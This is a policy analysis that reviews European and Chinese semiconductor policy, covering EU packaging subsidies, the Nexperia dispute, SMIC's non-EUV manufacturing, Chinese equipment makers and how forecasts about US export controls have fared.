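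European governments subsidise chip plants under a rule that a project must be the first of its kind in the EU. Industry associations told the Commission that it had favoured fabs under this rule and neglected other production steps. Packaging plants could still qualify, and companies planned two large ones.

In 2023, Intel announced a packaging plant near Wrocław, Poland, costing up to $4.6 billion. Together with its fab in Ireland and another planned in Magdeburg, Germany, Intel could have made chips from wafer to finished package inside the EU. It dropped the Polish and German projects in July 2025 to save money, three months after the auditors had warned about relying on a few big investments.

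The other plan came from Silicon Box, a Singaporean company that wants to build a €3.2 billion advanced packaging plant in Novara, Italy. The Commission approved €1.3 billion of Italian state aid for it in December 2024. The American packaging company Amkor has completed a smaller project, expanding its plant in Porto, Portugal, with equipment that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries moved from its fab in Dresden. The two companies opened the new lines in January 2024, so GlobalFoundries can now have chips made and packaged within the EU.

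In Southeast Asia, companies did more than governments. Infineon, for example, began building a packaging plant near Bangkok in January 2025. The EU signed a digital partnership with Singapore in 2023 that covers chips, but it does not pay for plants.

The proposed new law would make clear that the first-of-a-kind rule covers chip design, equipment, circuit boards, and advanced packaging and assembly. Its top priority is a plant that combines leading-edge fabrication with advanced packaging, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033. These dates support Lee and Kleinhans's earlier view that Europe was unlikely to get leading-edge fabrication this decade.

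The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* criticises the proposal for trying to do too much with too little money, and for pursuing advanced chips when Europe's needs and strengths lie elsewhere. The criticism is strong on packaging, because a plant for advanced AI chips would do little for a carmaker whose simple chips are sent to China for ordinary packaging.

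### Mapping: a partial view

The Chips Act assigned monitoring to the Commission and a new European Semiconductor Board, on which all member states sit. The Board helped develop early-warning indicators and a monitoring system called SCAN. But Lotito reports that monitoring still relies mainly on information about manufacturers and on customs data. Information about materials, equipment, design software, distributors and companies that use chips remains fragmented. In 2025 the auditors found that the crisis measures, which include orders requiring subsidised plants to serve critical sectors first, were not ready to use.

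Industry played a smaller role than Kleinhans and Lee wanted. The European Semiconductor Industry Association told the Commission that the alliance of chip companies had remained a weak adviser. A working group of the alliance reviewed the Act and published the Industry Advisory Group's *Industry Policy Blueprint for Semiconductor Sovereignty, Competitiveness and Resilience* (2026), but this was advice on legislation, not the standing exchange of information about supply that Kleinhans and Lee had asked for.

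The Trade and Technology Council was useful for a while. In December 2022 the EU and the United States agreed to warn each other of disruptions in chip supply. But ministers last met in April 2024, and the meetings lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office.

The hardest question is still how much companies should disclose. The December report describes how TSMC and Samsung reportedly left out information about their clients when the US government asked chipmakers for detailed business data in 2021, and how the Taiwanese and South Korean governments objected to the request. The European Commission now proposes a platform where companies would share aggregated data that is not commercially sensitive. Companies that join would be exempt from the Commission's emergency requests for information. The exemption should encourage companies to join, but aggregated data may not show which carmaker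 depends on which plant.

### The test case: Nexperia

That kind of dependence became a problem in autumn 2025. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company. It makes more than 100 billion simple parts a year, such as diodes and transistors, and a car may contain hundreds of them. Nexperia fabricates many of its chips in Hamburg and Manchester. But before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from its packaging plant in Dongguan, southern China, according to the head of its Chinese business in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

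On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, because it feared that Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court suspended him as chief executive the following week. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which left finished parts stuck in the country.

Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped work at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and cut production in the United States and Canada. The German parts supplier Bosch shortened working hours at some of its factories. In November Beijing began to allow exports for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order. But Nexperia's head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them, and the company remained split.

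The June report had warned that Europe could be caught between Washington and Beijing, and Nexperia's case came close to this. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape US restrictions on Wingtech. The Dutch government denied that American pressure had prompted its action, which drew quick retaliation from China.

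The case also supports the December report's argument that European fabs offer little protection if packaging takes place in China, although the problem was disrupted supply rather than tampering with chips. Chinese ownership made the dispute possible, but it is not the only source of risk. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics also had packaging plants in China in 2021, and an export ban could delay their chips.

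Packaging plants also depend on wafers, but Nexperia's Dongguan plant seems to have managed without those from the company's European fabs. The Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and has since resumed work, according to Yicai Global. If that report is right, the European fabs gave Nexperia's head office little leverage over the plant. This is not very surprising, because many fabs can make such simple parts.

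The European Commission cites Nexperia as one of the shocks that led to its new proposal. Better mapping might have shown carmakers how much they depended on one plant in Dongguan. Subsidies for advanced packaging would have helped less, because Nexperia's parts need conventional packaging.

More than a year later, both sides are in court. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and others for helping to enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures" (Zhang, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). The wording closely matches the June report's description of the Counter-Sanctions Law. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations.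 Nexperia also says it cannot get financial information about its own Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*, October 2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the order has no force in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. The day before the ruling, Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the company's two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). The officials the court put in charge of Nexperia are looking for investors to take a minority or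 majority stake. They deny planning to break up the company, but Wingtech says they themselves proposed separating the Chinese business, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

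## How the forecasts have fared since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its restrictions from named Chinese companies to the whole country. American suppliers needed a licence to sell equipment to any fab in China that made advanced memory chips or logic chips at 16/14 nm or below. Chinese buyers also lost access to the most powerful AI processors.

Kleinhans and Lee (2022) updated their forecasts that December in *China Semiconductor Observatory Baseline Report 2022*. They expected Chinese firms to compete internationally in packaging, chip design, and fabrication at mature nodes, which they now defined as 28 nm and above. In 2030, they wrote, China would probably still depend on foreigners for fabrication at 7 nm and below, design software, and chipmaking equipment. They thought the controls would work only if American allies adopted similar ones. They planned to take stock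 again in late 2023, but much of the best evidence is more recent.

### Fabrication without EUV

At the end of August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that SMIC had made at 7 nm. Two years later SMIC had a denser process, N+3, which it used for the Kirin 9030 in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. The research firm SemiAnalysis took the chip apart, and Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report a density of about 113 million transistors per square millimetre in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* TSMC's N6, a refined version of its 7 nm node, has about 108 million.

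The forecast that SMIC could not compete with the leaders on equal terms has held up. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) places SMIC's N+3 process well short of the 5 nm nodes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC was making Huawei's phone processors at 5 nm in 2020, before American rules stopped it, so Huawei's 2025 flagship phone had a less dense chip than its 2020 one. MERICS's *Semiconductors*, an online overview, puts SMIC roughly five years behind, counting from TSMC's first 7 nm production in 2018. The gap is already longer at 5 nm, and TSMC has moved on to 2 nm.

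The June report was wrong to call EUV critical for commercial-scale production below 14 nm. This claim was open to doubt even in 2021, because TSMC had started 7 nm production a year before any chipmaker used EUV commercially. The report's claim that EUV is necessary below 7 nm has held so far. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm node without EUV by combining several changes that are each plausible, but they expect this to take longer and cost more than the last step did.

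### What multiple patterning costs

SMIC lacks EUV, so it uses multiple patterning, which builds up one layer of a chip in several rounds. A single DUV exposure can print lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, measured center to center, but the finest wires in the Kirin 9030 are 32.5 nm apart.

The simplest solution is to expose the same layer more than once, with each exposure filling gaps left by the one before. For its tightest layers SMIC seems to use a method that needs fewer exposures but more processing. It prints coarse lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls behind, so there are twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the process halves the spacing again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC forms the fins of its transistors this way:

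128 nm → 64 nm → 32 nm

Every extra round of patterning takes machine time, must align with the earlier ones, and may introduce a defect. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which a 7 nm process without EUV needs about 19 multiple-patterning masks, against about 10 for TSMC's version with EUV. It also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has a defect density of about 0.14, roughly double that of TSMC's N5 and N6.

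The usual unit is defects per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is

*e*^(−defect density × chip area)

The table applies this to the Kirin 9030, which measures about 140 mm², and to an imaginary AI processor of 600 mm².

| Chip | At SMIC's defect density (0.14) | At half that density (0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 140 mm² | 82% | 91% |
| AI processor, 600 mm² | 43% | 66% |

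Actual yields differ from the calculated ones, partly because designers can switch off a faulty section of a chip and sell the rest. But the calculation shows why SMIC's defects are a minor problem for phone chips and a serious one for AI processors.

Huawei's chips also use more power. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this kind of gap partly to SMIC's process and partly to Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations old.

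### Chipmaking equipment

Chinese equipment makers have grown quickly. In 2021 Lee and Kleinhans estimated that these companies met under 8% of Chinese demand, and the 2022 update cites a foreign estimate of 15%. Analysts expected Naura to report up to $7.5 billion in revenue for 2025, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). AMEC ranked 13th in the world and SMEE 20th. The forecast that China would catch up in certain types of equipment looks sound. However, Lee and Kleinhans thought this was more likely in packaging than in fabrication, whereas Naura and AMEC have grown by selling machines that fabs use to etch and coat wafers.

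Lithography is still far behind. SMEE had hoped to release its 28 nm machine in 2021 but did not. In late 2023 one of its shareholders announced that the machine existed, then retracted the claim. A possible breakthrough came from a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, which took in teams from SMEE and the start-up Yuliangsheng. Potkin (2026) reports for Reuters that the company has begun mass production of immersion DUV machines, which use a layer of water under the lens to print finer patterns. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with first deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A single unnamed source identified the company and said that the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's.

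Five machines are few compared with the roughly 130 that ASML expects to ship in 2026, a comparison James (2026) also makes in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. China's own imports are a better comparison. The country imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, so 20 working machines would cover a little under half of a year's imports. They would be most valuable if imports stopped. The Netherlands already restricts exports of some immersion machines, and the MATCH Act, a bill that the US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would ban selling or servicing any immersion machine in China.

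A lithography machine also needs several other products to work. Tokyo Electron of Japan has about 90% of the market for the equipment that coats wafers with photoresist and develops them after exposure. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography. Nata Optoelectronic has expanded its production line but sold little from it. This fits the June report's view that Chinese chemical companies were unlikely to compete at the cutting edge.

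Forecasts differ on how soon China could do without ASML. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use ASML's history to forecast Chinese immersion DUV in the mid-2030s and EUV in the late 2030s. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because Low and colleagues count only large-scale commercial use, and for 13 years ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial.

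The clearest mistake was the 2022 update's forecast that China was unlikely to have even a prototype EUV machine by 2030. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, 2025) reports, citing two people with knowledge of the project, that a team in Shenzhen completed one in early 2025. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

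The June 2021 wording, that a working EUV machine was many years away unless foreign companies helped, has held up better. Foreign companies did help in a sense, though unintentionally, because former ASML engineers built the prototype with parts from old ASML machines and restricted components made by Nikon and Canon. The main remaining obstacle is optics of the kind Zeiss makes for ASML, but the light source is also a problem. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up's prototype that is three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds.

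Lee and Kleinhans thought it nearly impossible to replace every type of American machine within a decade, by 2031. An advanced production line with only Chinese equipment is still a proposal. Thirteen industry executives have called for one at 7 nm as part of a plan for 2026 to 2030, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026), which cites the newspaper Nikkei.

### Design software

In mid-2025 the US government restricted sales of chip design software to China by Synopsys, Cadence and others. These restrictions were much broader than the 2022 controls, which had covered only tools for advanced chips. The government lifted the new restrictions less than two months later, as part of a trade deal that also concerned rare earths.

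Huawei is still on the Entity List, but it has released a series of phone processors on new SMIC nodes without support from American design-software vendors. This counts against the 2022 update's claim that a company "cannot design competitive chips" without them, although the Kirin 9030 is barely competitive. Old or pirated copies of American software cannot be the whole explanation, because the nodes are new. Ahmad and Wagner credit tools that Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities built.

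The Kirin 9030 may show the limits of those tools. Designers build circuits from a library of standard cells, and TSMC's N6 process offers one library for small size and another for speed. The Kirin 9030 seems to use only one library. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this to SMIC's smaller customer base and the narrower choice of Chinese design software.

Huawei's achievement is hard for smaller firms to copy. The 2022 forecast was that Chinese vendors could replace American tools for some stages of chip design by 2030, more easily for analog and older chips than for the newest. Huada Empyrean, the largest of these vendors, aimed to cover the whole design process for cutting-edge logic chips by the end of the decade. It is too early to judge the forecast, but Huawei's progress makes it look a little cautious.

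### AI chips

According to the June report, China's best chance of reaching the frontier was in chip design. Chinese companies now design AI processors in large numbers. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. Ahmad and Wagner expect Cambricon, an AI chip specialist, to supply TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

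Chinese AI chip designers have difficulty getting their chips made. TSMC made many of the Chinese-designed chips that Kleinhans and Lee listed in 2022. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that, by mid-2026, 15 Chinese AI chip companies were competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity, which they consider a more immediate constraint than design skill. In January 2026, the United States began approving exports of Nvidia's H200 processor under strict conditions, which gives Chinese buyers some relief but Chinese designers a strong competitor.

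The authors wrote in 2022 that SMIC seemed content with mature nodes, but that capacity might grow if the state put strategy ahead of profit and SMIC changed course. Something like this has happened. SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong's group, and Ahmad and Wagner say the government ordered it to. The forecast for design remains undecided, because Chinese designers cannot reach the frontier while Chinese fabs are generations behind it.

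### Mature nodes, memory and packaging

The forecast of growth at mature nodes has proved right. The consultancy Yole Group put China's share of world foundry capacity, at all nodes, at 21% in 2024 and expects it to reach 30% by 2030, more than Taiwan's share, according to CRN Asia's *China could overtake Taiwan as world's biggest chip manufacturer by 2030*. The June report had raised concerns about waste, but in the first half of 2026 Chinese foundries ran at full capacity, raised prices and made money at mature nodes. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, attributes this mainly to Chinese customers.

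In 2022 Kleinhans and Lee expected foreign companies to rely more and more on Chinese fabs. At SMIC, at least, growth has instead come from the home market. China accounted for 90.8% of SMIC's record $3.19 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to company figures reported in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). Foreign companies may still buy SMIC's chips through Chinese design firms or inside finished goods.

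China's memory industry has done as well as the June report forecast. According to MERICS, China's share of the world market for DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years, largely because of CXMT. Tom's Hardware expects CXMT to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020 and 25,000 fewer than Micron. This comparison overstates CXMT's memory output relative to Micron's, because a less advanced process fits less memory on each wafer. SemiAnalysis found CXMT and Samsung memory in different versions of the same Huawei phone, and CXMT's was about one generation behind. In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on a newer process, but it has no EUV machines, which its rivals increasingly use.

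YMTC, China's main maker of storage chips, has faced tighter restrictions since the United States put it on the Entity List in December 2022. The MATCH Act would write restrictions on both memory makers into law.

China is still a leader in ordinary packaging, as Lee and Kleinhans expected, but Huawei is relying more on advanced packaging than they foresaw. On 7 September 2026 it launched a phone with the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks logic circuits in layers to shorten the distance signals travel, according to Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Huawei expects such stacking to match the transistor density of a leading foundry's 1.4 nm-class node by 2031.

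Ahmad and Wagner explain that the comparison is misleading because Huawei adds up the transistors in all the layers and divides by the area of one layer, which gives 295 million per square millimetre in 2031. By the same method, a stacked AI processor that AMD planned for 2026 reaches 460 million. Stacking can make up for part of SMIC's lag, but companies with better fabs can stack chips too.

### Four measures of self-sufficiency

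The June report's sceptical view of China's overall targets has held up. Shen's *China to fall far short of IC self-sufficiency goal by 2025* cites an IC Insights forecast that fabs in China would gain only 3.5 percentage points of the Chinese market between 2020 and 2025. Later figures from TechInsights imply a gain of 2.5 points, so even this modest forecast was slightly too high.

Much larger figures are also in circulation, because analysts count different things.

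| Source | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights, 2025 | 18% | Value of chips made in China, foreign-owned fabs included, with the Chinese market |
| Nikkei, cited by TrendForce, 2024 | 33% | Supply from Chinese companies with domestic supply as a whole |
| Yole Group | 71% | Foundry capacity in China with the needs of its electronics factories |
| Yole Group | 112% | The same capacity with the needs of Chinese buyers of electronics |

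The 33% is higher than the 18% even though it leaves out foreign companies, probably because it counts chips that TSMC makes for Chinese design firms as Chinese. Yole Group's *Semiconductor Industry 2025* compares capacity instead of sales, so a wafer of cheap power chips can count for as much as a wafer of AI processors. The 33% is the right baseline for the industry executives' 2030 target of 80%, which would require that share to more than double in six years.

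### Minerals

Lee and Kleinhans thought Beijing was unlikely to exploit its dominance in minerals, but cautioned that this could change if relations worsened. Relations did worsen, and in August 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, which are used in certain chips and optical parts. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024 and extended licensing to several rare earths in April 2025.

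The June forecast was therefore right about the circumstances but wrong about what China would do. The 2022 update came closer, predicting that Beijing would eventually answer the American controls with "asymmetrical retaliation", including against US allies and their companies. European firms had to apply for the same licences, and during the Nexperia dispute China also stopped exports of finished chips.

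China's mineral controls proved to be effective leverage. In 2025, Washington lifted its restrictions on design software in a deal tied to rare earths. That November, China suspended some of its mineral controls for a year, and the United States cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. The June report had focused more on the strength of each country's chokepoints than on how one could cancel out another.

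### Did the controls slow China down?

People inside the Chinese EUV project told Reuters that export restrictions had held back China's progress for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. This is good evidence, since they have little reason to overstate the effect of US policy. The shortage of 7 nm capacity and SMIC's high defect rate also suggest that the controls worked.

The opposing view is that the controls gave Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought foreign products. Industry observers quoted in Ma's report on SMIC say substitution is now irreversible, whether the United States tightens or relaxes its rules. Global Times, which published the report, is a state outlet with an interest in promoting that view. But the argument fits what happened before the controls, when Chinese fabs avoided local equipment and China missed its targets despite large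 subsidies.

Ahmad and Wagner accept parts of both views. They write that the controls made advanced chipmaking in China more expensive and difficult without stopping its progress, and that China is still not closing the gap with TSMC. The controls did not achieve the American aim of 2022, which was to stop progress at about 14 nm, but they have so far kept China well behind.

The two effects are hard to separate from other developments. SMIC's record sales owe much to worldwide demand for AI hardware, and Beijing was already pressing chipmakers to buy local equipment by 2021. By value, fabs in China raised their share of the home market by only 2.5 percentage points in five years, a modest gain for a substitution drive that many commentators call a turning point.

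Lithography will probably determine which effect matters more. If Low and colleagues are right, Chinese fabs will depend on foreign DUV machines until the mid-2030s, and the controls will have gained the United States more than ten years. If Patel is right, the delay will be much shorter, and ASML will face a Chinese competitor that the controls helped create.
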